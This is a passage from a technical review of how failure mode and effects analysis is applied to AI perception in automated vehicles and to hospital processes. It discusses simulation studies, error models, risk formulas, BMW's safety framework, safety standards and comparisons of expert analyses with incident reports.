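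Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts the gaps between them and adjusts the car's speed to reach the nearest gap it can use. They ran 18,356 crossings, 8,695 without hallucinations and 9,661 with one of six kinds.

They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, and

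odds ratio = odds with the hallucination ÷ odds without it

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The table below presents the six kinds as FMEA rows. The effects listed are one interpretation of how the control software would respond.

| Failure mode | What the simulation injected | Effect on the car | Odds ratio of collision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing vehicle disappears | Enters a gap that is occupied | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) |
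| Blind region | Every vehicle within a 40° to 60° strip disappears | Enters a gap that is occupied | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear rotated by 5° to 25° | Misjudges where the gaps are | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) |
| Phantom | A vehicle appears that does not exist | Times its crossing around a false vehicle | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) |
| Latency | Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | Acts on old positions | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) |
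| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100% | Passes closer to other vehicles | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) |

The first five clearly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift did not clearly raise them, since its interval includes 1, but it reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle by 1.52 metres, from 8.62 metres. Nascimento and colleagues interpret this as a hidden risk that could cause collisions in tighter traffic.

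The distance results look doubtful, however. The simulation activated hallucinations with probabilities from 1% to 50%. At 1%, the closest distance fell by 1.62 metres, almost as much as at 50% (1.77 metres). But in half of the 1% conditions, a single draw at the start decided whether the hallucination would occur in that run, so about 99 in 100 of those runs had none and should have looked like the baseline. Something else may have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results make more sense, with no significant change at 1% or 5% and an odds ratio of 8.53 at 50%.

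A team could use the odds ratios to decide which rows to work on first, but not to fill in the occurrence ratings, because the researchers chose how often each hallucination arose. The collision rates are also unrealistic. The published standard errors imply that the car crashed in about 1.3% of crossings even without a hallucination, which would be intolerable on a real road. The study also doesn't measure severity, since it counts a scrape and a high-speed crash alike.

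The results also depend heavily on this one junction. Rotating the perceived vehicles 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. The traffic came from the left, so a junction with traffic from the right might well give the opposite result. Hiding the first vehicle, or adding a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds by about six, while doing the same with the third vehicle cut them to about a quarter. A small change in the vehicles' starting positions could reverse that last result, so it doesn't show that missing the third vehicle is safer.

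The scenario has no pedestrians and no stationary vehicle in the car's own lane, so it cannot provide the effect for the lidar row at the start of this account. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that their figures apply only to the junction and the simplified control software they tested. A team would have to repeat the runs with its own control software for each type of road and traffic in its operational design domain.

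### Error models fitted to recordings

For the junction, the researchers chose the size and frequency of each error. A perception error model instead takes these figures from recordings of real driving. It replaces the sensors and perception software in the simulation, so engineers avoid the slow, difficult work of generating realistic camera images or laser reflections.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. They ran Apollo's perception software on the recordings and compared its output with the correct labels. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30° wide, and grouped the objects in each zone by four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility level, they estimated the size of the position errors, the probability that the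 software would continue to detect an object it had just detected, and the probability that it would detect an object it had just missed.

During a simulation, the simulator passes the true list of objects to the error model. The model deletes some objects and shifts others, and the driving software receives the altered list.

Using two probabilities instead of a single detection rate makes a large difference to the estimated length of a run of misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector processes two frames a second and finds a vehicle in 90% of them. If misses are independent between frames, a run of misses lasts 0.56 seconds on average. Suppose instead that, in each frame, the detector has a 0.98 probability of keeping a vehicle it found in the previous frame and a 0.18 probability of recovering one it missed. It still finds the vehicle in 90% of frames, but a run of misses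 lasts 2.8 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres during the shorter run and 39 metres during the longer one. An FMEA row based only on the 90% rate would be the same for both detectors.

Piazzoni and colleagues compared three sensor set-ups: a front camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar. They ran each one 500 times in three situations. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the other two never did. When following a slower vehicle, the camera-only car came too close in 61.6% of runs. With both present, it came too close in 59.0%, because the car drove more slowly with two obstacles ahead.

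The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did, but placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the driving software did not foresee the collision. The better entry in an FMEA worksheet is therefore "reports a pedestrian in the wrong place". A team that looked only at detection rates would have written "misses a pedestrian" and tried to fix the wrong problem.

The lidar's 500 runs without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem. They are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, as with the Radiation Planning Assistant's 500 scans. The model also has little data for zones where recordings are sparse, so it fills them in from neighbouring zones. It only deletes or shifts real objects, so it cannot simulate detections of objects that aren't there.

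Some researchers think the distribution of errors matters more than realistic images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes a study of automatic emergency braking that used error models to estimate the probability of failure. According to that study, photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the simulated errors have the right characteristics. This is reasonable, but it is hard to prove that the errors have those characteristics. Piazzoni and colleagues say that a proper check would compare the simulated car's behaviour with a real car's on a test track. Comparing only the errors is easier but less convincing.

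### From missed vehicles to collisions per hour

An error model shows what happens after a miss in a chosen situation. To rate the risk, a team also needs to know how often cars are in a situation where a miss would matter. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked this out for motorway driving. They are from Intel and Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and their basic formula is simple:

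collision rate = rate of severe misses × probability of being in a dangerous situation

A severe miss is one that could lead to a collision with serious or fatal injuries. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car would reach it within five seconds. Oboril and colleagues used 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how common these situations are. The probability varies with speed, so they calculated it for three speed ranges.

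| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five would therefore cause a collision. The next step is to choose a target. German accident figures for 2019 imply one severe motorway accident for every 130,000 hours of human driving, and Oboril and colleagues wanted an automated car to be roughly ten times as safe, with a mean of 10⁶ hours between failures. This allows a collision rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, so

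permitted rate of severe misses = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

The perception system may therefore make at most one severe miss every 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues state the requirement more loosely, as an error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The same formula can convert a measured error rate into a collision rate. Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector called PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gives about 12 errors an hour. Multiplying that by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions an hour, or one every 25 minutes. They present this only as an illustration. The detector was an academic one using a single type of sensor, and they assumed the worst case, in which the car drives at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead is stationary.

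The time between collisions depends heavily on what counts as an error. It rises from 25 minutes to more than two hours if the 17 frames are counted as three errors instead of 17. Neither count is quite right, because a miss lasting half a second is more dangerous than a one-frame miss but not necessarily as dangerous as several separate misses. Oboril and colleagues planned to include duration in a later version.

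The formula also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. This seems unlikely, since heavy spray both hides vehicles and makes traffic brake. If misses are three times as common in dangerous situations, the share of misses that cause collisions rises from 20% to 43%, and the collision rate more than doubles for the same overall rate of misses. At worst, every miss occurs in a dangerous situation, and the collision rate is five times what the formula predicts. The recordings also show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer following distance would be in danger less often.

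For an FMEA, the formula is useful because it separates two quantities that an occurrence rating tends to mix: how often the detector fails and how often the failure matters. A team would still need about 600,000 hours of labelled driving without a severe miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector makes fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour. Demonstrating the collision target directly would take about three million hours of driving without a severe collision, so the formula cuts the driving required by a factor of five, but the example has only 1.4 hours.

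### Searching for scenarios that fail

When a system is reliable, ordinary simulation finds very few failures. Engineers therefore turn to search methods, which use the results of each run to make the next one more dangerous.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two such methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They are from Stanford University and Torc, the company behind the ML FMEA. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the simulator adds an error to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. They assumed that these errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance.

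The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the errors. The program loses points for a run without a collision, and more points the further the truck stayed from the other vehicle. It also loses points for choosing unlikely errors, which pushes it towards the most plausible way to cause a crash. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, generates 500 sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains a generative model on those, and repeats.

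| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

All three rows describe the same truck in the same scenario. The 94.6% shows how well the program had learned to cause collisions, and using it as an occurrence rating would be a serious mistake. Only the random runs give direct evidence about frequency. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the true rate under the assumed errors is probably below 0.15%. This is not a rate for real roads, because Warner and colleagues chose the error distribution as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor rather than measuring it. They also did not examine the gap between simulation and reality.

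Adaptive stress testing found collisions at a computing cost of about two cents each, but they tended to follow a single pattern and relied on much less likely errors. The diffusion method cost about 52 cents per collision and found more varied and more plausible ones. A team filling in a worksheet would probably prefer the diffusion method, because multiple versions of the same crash take up only one row.

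Warner and colleagues also show how to turn a set of simulated crashes into a row of the failure mode and effects analysis. They grouped the error sequences from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns and replayed them. Each pattern caused collisions again, both in the original scenario and in similar ones. Collisions occurred only when the truck perceived the other vehicle too far to the left. The row can therefore list the failure mode as "reports a merging vehicle to the left of its true position", which is specific enough for engineers to act on, and they can test any remedy against the stored patterns.

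Some of the crashes a search finds are not the software's fault. Avoiding four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for testing critical situations create some that the vehicle could not physically handle. A team should remove such cases before blaming the planner, although it may still want an FMEA row for the perception error that led to them.

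Li and colleagues examined eight open-source driving systems and found that most of them could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Engineers tend to assume that this won't happen and that they therefore need only test near the limit. A search that concentrates on extreme situations could miss failures in fairly ordinary ones.

A team can recover a frequency from a search if it knows how much the search favoured each scenario. This technique, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight:

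weight = probability of the scenario in real driving ÷ probability that the search chose it

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. For example, suppose a vehicle cuts in during heavy spray on one drive in 10,000, but the search samples this scenario in half of its 100 runs. If 45 of those 50 runs fail and all other runs pass, the raw failure share is 45%. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 45 × 0.0002 ÷ 100, or nine failures in 100,000 drives.

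The estimate is right on average, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that it is hard to know how far to trust it after a limited number of simulations. A few failures with large weights can dominate the sum. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, said they already use related methods but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

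The weights also require the real probability of each scenario, which no simulation can provide. Recordings of ordinary traffic help, but they contain very few crashes or near-crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore adjusts how often simulated drivers make each type of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real accident statistics. The method assumes that doubling a mistake's frequency doubles the crashes it causes, and it works only for types of crash already in accident records.

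## The case for combining the sources, and what standards require

Engineers who simulate failures take their probabilities from traffic recordings and accident statistics, and they need expertise to choose which situations to simulate. Some engineers conclude that each source can fill only certain cells of the FMEA worksheet. They want experts to start the analysis, because a new system has no data. The team would then keep a single record and correct it with test results, simulations and field reports for as long as the product is in use.

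Several methods already do part of this. The hospital in Erlangen extended an expert list with incident reports, Adee's team filled an expert diagram with probabilities from recordings, and the ML FMEA has a step for analysing feedback from use. None of them calculates how much risk the whole system poses.

### Working back from a fatality rate

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW made that calculation for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The team came from BMW, the consultancies Exida and Eracons, and the Technical University of Munich. Their framework is not an FMEA, but it also covers how a system can fail, how often, and with what effect. The figures in their examples are illustrative, not BMW's own.

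Experts begin by listing traffic situations and the ways the car could behave dangerously in each, leaving out causes at this stage. Rain, for example, makes late braking more likely but does not change its consequences, so it does not need its own entry yet. Werling and colleagues also check field data for situations the experts have missed, and concede that they know of no approach that can guarantee a complete list.

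In one situation, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car behind it has to notice the obstacle. The risk is a product of four numbers:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of no reaction × probability of a collision × probability of injury

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the situation | 0.02 an hour (once in 50 hours) | Data from customers' cars |
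| Probability that the car does not react | 1, to find the risk without any safeguard | Assumption, replaced later by test results |
| Probability of a collision if it does not react | 1 | Reasoning from how the situation is defined |
| Probability that a collision is fatal | 0.1 | Accident statistics |

Without a safeguard, the car would cause 0.002 fatal accidents an hour, or one every 500 hours. Werling and colleagues allow 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents an hour from this situation, so the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in two million. In an FMEA, the team could use this limit as a target for the occurrence rating before building anything.

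Some situations need no safeguard. For example, a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare that the risk is acceptable even if the car never reacts. In other cases, the required failure rate is unrealistically low, and the team should change the product. In the paper's example, the engineers advise leaving out automatic lane changing.

For the blocked lane, testing the complete car would take about two million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. The engineers therefore give the car three detection channels, using radar, camera and lidar, and make it brake whenever at least two of them detect the obstacle. They estimate each channel's failure probability separately:

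estimated probability = (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a channel that has never failed from getting an estimate of zero. In 1,000 runs on a test track, the three channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives estimates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. (One of the paper's examples misprints these estimates as ten times smaller.) If the channels fail independently, two or more will fail together in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 runs without a failure, so splitting the system into channels cuts the testing about a hundredfold.

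The result is still 22 times the target. By the same formula, it would meet the target after about 4,700 runs in total if no channel fails again. But 4,700 runs without a joint failure would directly show only that the joint failure rate is below about 0.06%, at 95% confidence, and that limit is more than a thousand times the target. The rest of the claim depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

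### From fault trees to Bayesian networks

That assumption is often wrong. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. Rain is another shared influence because it both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

A fault tree handles such links poorly. It starts from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake", and traces it down to component failures through AND and OR gates. Every event in the tree either happens or does not. Werling and colleagues use fault trees early in a project, when the team has mostly assumptions to work with, and later move to a Bayesian network.

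To convert a tree to a network, the team turns each component failure into a node with its own probability, and each gate into a node whose probability table contains only ones and zeros. For the three channels, the probability that the car does not brake is 1 if two or more have failed, and 0 otherwise. At this point the network gives the same result as the tree. The team can then add a node for a shared condition, with arrows to every channel it affects.

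The earlier spray example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the car's camera has the same miss rates as its lidar (12% for the 2% of vehicles in heavy spray, 0.1% for the rest and about 0.34% overall), and that within each condition the two sensors fail independently. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint miss rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With spray as a shared cause, the rate is

0.02 × 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁴

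or 25 times as high. The network also works from effects back to causes. A miss by the lidar makes spray likely, which raises the probability that the camera has missed the vehicle too from 0.34% to 8.6%.

New data change one table at a time. Suppose the camera's 12% miss rate in spray came from 98 runs with 11 misses, and another 100 runs produce 36 misses. The estimate for that cell rises to 24%, and the joint miss rate doubles with no change to the rest of the network. A team that keeps its occurrence ratings in a worksheet would have to find every affected row by hand.

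Separate tables also let a team use each source only for what it can show. Customers' cars usually carry an older generation of sensors, so their data can show how often a lane is partly blocked but not how well the new lidar detects the obstacle. Werling and colleagues measure detection with development cars that carry the new sensors, and they stage the rare situations on a test track.

### Testing the experts' list of causes

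Experts propose conditions to include in the network, and the team then runs experiments to find out which ones matter. In the paper's example, engineers suspect that four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped car: its sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain.

The engineers first change one factor at a time, with 20 runs at each of five settings (100 in total), and find that offset and speed matter. They then test all 16 combinations of high and low values, with six runs each. These 96 runs show that the angle also matters and make the estimates about a third more precise.

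Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so the reason is easy to see. With −1 for a low value and +1 for a high one, the detection distance is

3 + offset − 2 × angle + 3 × speed − 2 × angle × speed + random error

The one-at-a-time test could not find the effect because it changed the angle only at low speed, where the two terms containing the angle cancel out. Ordinary FMEA has the same weakness. However, the experiment can test only the listed factors, so a condition that no expert suspects will stay out of the network unless other data reveal it.

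### Estimating and reducing the remaining risk

With the network complete, the engineers draw random encounters from it and calculate what happens in each. A late detection does not count as a total failure, because the car may still slow down before the impact:

impact speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left when braking starts)

At 60 km/h and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car that starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 30 km/h, while one that starts 20 metres away stops just in time. An injury model based on accident data then converts the impact speed and the vehicles' masses into a probability of injury. This bases the severity column on data, unlike a single rating for "hits a stationary vehicle".

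In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The illustrative rate for human drivers across all situations is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, so this one situation would make the automated car more than seven times as dangerous as a human driver. The published margin of about 19% covers only the randomness of the simulation, not mistakes in the network or its inputs.

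The engineers next use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs most affect the result. Speed has the largest effect, while more accurate braking control would hardly help. They reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because customers could then rarely use it. They also keep the short delay in which each channel confirms a detection, since removing it would cause false braking. Data from customers' cars show that drivers stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. They choose this limit to keep the total risk within its budget, though the paper does not give the new figure.

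After release, BMW's engineers watch for situations they overlooked and for changes in traffic, which automated cars might cause. In one example, a team works around the clock to review every emergency stop in the fleet, and a cluster on one stretch of road leads to an immediate shutdown of the system there. Werling and colleagues report that the real system is operating "within the expected norms", but they publish no counts, so outsiders cannot compare the predicted risk with the outcome.

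### Duties to collect data and duties to revise the analysis

A company can collect a lot of field data without changing its failure mode and effects analysis. Standards and laws are therefore worth checking for both a duty to monitor the product and a separate duty to act on the results.

For cars, clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers monitoring during operation and calls for the findings to feed back into development. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker Qualcomm, summarises ISO/PAS 8800. According to the paper, the standard calls for developers to link each safety requirement to requirements for the dataset, analyse the dataset for gaps that could affect safety, and use weaknesses found in operation when they write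 safety requirements. The paper suggests FMEA as one method for analysing the model.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe. ISO 14971 governs risk management for medical devices. The EU AI Act requires risk management (Article 9) and monitoring after sale (Article 72) for high-risk systems.

| Document | Duty to collect | Duty to revise |
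|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Monitor the system in the field | Feed the findings back into development |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitor the AI system throughout operation | Respond to unacceptable risks; approve a changed AI system again before release |
| UL 4600 | Track safety indicators in use | Update the safety case when the evidence no longer supports it |
| ISO 14971 | Gather and review information from production and use | Reassess the risks if there is a new hazard or a risk is no longer acceptable |
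| EU AI Act | Gather and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime (Article 72) | Evaluate risks that those data reveal, and keep the risk management up to date (Article 9) |

None of these texts specifies how many failures require a change in an occurrence rating. A hospital could satisfy them by using a statistical test like the one in Erlangen or by reviewing the ratings at a yearly meeting.

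The AI Act applies more directly to medical software than to cars. As adopted in 2024, it leaves vehicles largely to the EU's type-approval rules, and Articles 9 and 72 do not apply to them directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) finds no specific EU rules for AI software in vehicles, only the general approval requirements and those for automated driving. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which the EU rules incorporate, does require monitoring in the field. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the AI Act, so providers need to check the current text for application dates.

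### When "not safety-critical" is the wrong label

These duties help only if a company analyses the component. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure), and how easily people can avoid harm (controllability). A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that engineers wrongly treat AI components rated QM as harmless.

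Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate this 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability, which comes out as QM. An exposure of 3 would have made it level A, so the label depends on the situation being rare. ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this point. If people could be hurt and could not always avoid the harm, developers have to assess the remaining risk. (Abbaspour and colleagues word this test inconsistently, once as "and" and once as "or", but "and" makes more sense, because a failure that cannot injure anyone is not a safety hazard.)

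The argument is convincing for an analysis that starts from broken parts, because the software in this example has learned the difference between two kinds of road badly but is not broken. VDA takes the same position in its guide, recommending SOTIF analysis even for comfort functions without a safety rating. But Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the risk in the example exceeds the acceptable level, and they derive safety requirements from that assumption.

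The requirements also show how easily numerical limits can conflict. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and may make at most one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if a "false classification" means an error that lasts much longer than one output.

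### Outcomes without a method

Werling and colleagues object that the standards set goals for developers without explaining how to meet them. ISO 21448 suggests breaking an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for components, but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this breakdown already exists. A team building a lidar detector can therefore follow both documents and still not know how many vehicles the detector is allowed to miss.

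VDA's guide helps with part of the problem. It compares 15 methods and rates how useful each is during concept, design, implementation and testing, and maintenance. For a safety-related system, engineers following the guide start with an FMEA of the whole system and add a fault tree and a software analysis at higher safety levels. They also review the analysis when problems arise in the field, and reassess an analysis before reusing it elsewhere. For example, if a supplier has shown that a sensor works up to 85°C but the carmaker mounts it where temperatures reach 100°C, the carmaker has to enter that gap as a new or changed risk.

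The guide is not binding, and its future is uncertain. VDA first publishes such guides as drafts, which are open to comment for three months, according to *Current Yellow Volumes*, a page from VDA QMC, the association's quality centre. Comments on this one closed on 21 January 2026, and the final version was due by the end of March, according to VDA QMC's *Project groups status* (2026). In March, however, VDA QMC was forecasting a draft for the second quarter of 2027, and in June it listed the next step as a project application.

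The guide does not supply the missing calculation either. VDA considers fault trees mainly a qualitative tool for software because it sees no reliable failure probabilities there. Werling and colleagues agree about bugs, which they control through careful development and review. They measure only performance limitations, such as a detector missing a vehicle, because test runs do give a rate for those. An FMEA team can make the same division by giving a measured occurrence rating to "lidar misses a stopped vehicle in spray" but not to "voting software ignores a valid signal."

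The best argument for not prescribing a method in the standards is that they have to cover many products and a compulsory method would soon be out of date. BMW's work supports this to a degree, since its engineers devised a method and obtained approval without a standard that prescribed one. But they had data from customers' cars, a development fleet, a test track and accident statistics. A small company with a few vehicles could draw the same network but would have to fill much of it with guesses. It would help if standards at least required companies to mark which numbers they had measured and which they had assumed, so that reviewers could distinguish an analysis based on data from one based largely on guesses.

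## Do experts and incident records find the same failures?

Running expert meetings alongside a reporting system makes sense only if each finds failures the other misses. Engineers who want experts to lead the analysis expect incident reports to add little to a careful list of failure modes, while those who favour field records expect the reports to add a lot. Several hospitals have tested this by comparing the failure modes in an FMEA with the incidents staff reported.

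These tests mostly concern people giving drugs or planning radiotherapy, not trained models. They measure how well a group in a meeting foresees failures and how much of what goes wrong is reported. Both findings apply to AI products, whose makers hold the same kind of meeting and rely on the same kind of report. The tests provide little evidence on whether experts can foresee the inputs on which a model errs, because engineers often cannot explain why a detector missed a motorcycle, whereas a nurse who skips a dose can usually explain why.

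### Incidents missing from the experts' lists

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at two English teaching hospitals. Each team analysed how its hospital prescribes, gives and monitors the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed omitted doses (seven reports), which were the most commonly reported failure, or prescriptions for the wrong route into the body (two reports).

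A similar gap appeared at a UK cancer centre. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared an FMEA of lung radiotherapy with two years of incident reports, a period in which the centre treated 750 patients. A physicist drafted 34 failure modes, and a team of seven removed two and added four. The resulting list of 36 did not predict 13 of the 38 reported incidents:

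- six delays
- three problems with appointment times
- two failures to take a required image
- one failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed
- one software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable

Gilmore and Rowbottom think their team talked mainly about wrong actions and too little about missing or late ones. The scoring may also have discouraged people from listing failures, such as delays, that have no measurable physical consequence. They suggest asking at every step what ensures that it happens. The "missing" and "delayed" categories in the AIAG and VDA handbook prompt much the same question, so a team that worked through them might have done better.

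Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, examined the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. Their FMEA listed 63 failure modes. It missed 13 (39%) of the 33 relevant near misses recorded in the department's reporting system over two and a half years. Yang and colleagues put this at 17% of actual failure modes, but they divided by all 76 failure modes on the two lists combined, including 43 that nobody had reported.

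The table adds the hospital in Erlangen, counting only its adverse events and near misses.

| Study | Process | Incidents compared | Incidents the experts had foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Stereotactic radiotherapy planning | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | General radiotherapy | 37 | 22 (59%) |

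The close agreement is partly luck, because with only 22 incidents the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The agreement also depends on how broadly the experts word their rows. The lung team's row "planner produces undeliverable plan" covers several mistakes, so it matches more incidents than a narrower row would.

Two of the studies suggest that the failures FMEA misses are mostly minor. The 13 events that Yang's FMEA missed ranked in the lower half by RPN and were significantly less severe than the failures it listed. At the UK centre, the four failure modes the team added afterwards had RPNs between 2 and 64, and no incident harmed a patient.

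However, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on Yang's study, reports that three of the 13 had severe or critical ratings in the reporting system. In Erlangen, the added failure modes were about as serious as the original ones. Kornek and colleagues suggest that this is because they set aside reports with negligible effects before deriving new failure modes. That seems plausible, because most reports describe minor problems and will lead to mostly minor additions unless someone filters them first.

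### Ratings and report counts

Shebl and colleagues also compared the FMEA teams' probability score for each failure with how often staff reported it, and found little relationship. The teams expected most of the failures to occur at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

This evidence against the experts is weaker than it looks, because incident databases can miss most failures. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which spontaneous reporting caught only 1% of prescribing errors, and another in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. A failure that happens once a month happens 36 times in three years. If staff report 6% of such failures, the database will contain about two reports, and if they report 1%, it will probably contain none. The teams' frequency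 estimates could therefore have been right even if the database contained few or no reports of the failure.

The lung study shows a similar mismatch. Its team expected positioning errors of less than 5 millimetres in 2% to 5% of cases and gave them an occurrence rating of 9. These errors were not among the five failures that staff reported most, all of which the team had rated 3 or 4. Staff may not think such small errors are worth reporting. Which failures get reported also depends on who reports them. Physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports, and no doctor submitted any directly.

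### Failures that nobody reported

The experts' lists also contain many failures that are missing from the incident records. Nobody reported 43 of the 63 failure modes in Yang's study or 12 of the original 23 in Erlangen. At the UK centre, five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 matched incidents. The other seven incidents can involve at most seven more failure modes, so at least 24 of the centre's 36 had no reports.

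Some failures that experts list are missing from incident records only because they are too rare to have happened yet. If a failure occurs once in five years on average, there is a 78% chance that it will not occur in 15 months, the length of the Erlangen study. The lung team's list included treating the wrong patient, which it rated 10 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and this failure belongs in the table even if the centre never has such a case.

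Good controls can also keep a failure out of the reports. If the software locks a treatment plan after approval, nobody can change the plan by accident, so there is nothing to report. If the control is instead a check by a second person, each error they catch is a near miss that someone could report. When such a check is the only safeguard and the records contain no near misses, either the error is rare or staff are correcting it without reporting it.

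Under-reporting is the most worrying explanation, because the failure may be common and may be reaching patients. A hospital could look for unreported failures in a random sample of patient records. It could also plant errors to test whether its checks catch them, as Nealon and colleagues did with the Radiation Planning Assistant.

### Experts also disagree with each other

Some of the mismatch between experts and records would probably appear between any two lists of failures. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day about a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. The workshops had different participants, five in each, with matching professional backgrounds. One group spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks, while the other spent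 two hours using a "what if" method and listed 61.

Only 16 of the FMEA group's 72 risks had a full match in the "what if" group's list, and another 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious had a full match. The different methods and the shorter "what if" workshop probably explain some of this. Even so, a 60% match between a team's FMEA and its incident reports may be no worse than the match between two groups of experts.

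Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48). They then added the category of partial matches and settled the remaining differences by discussion. The percentages in the table above may depend just as much on who did the matching.

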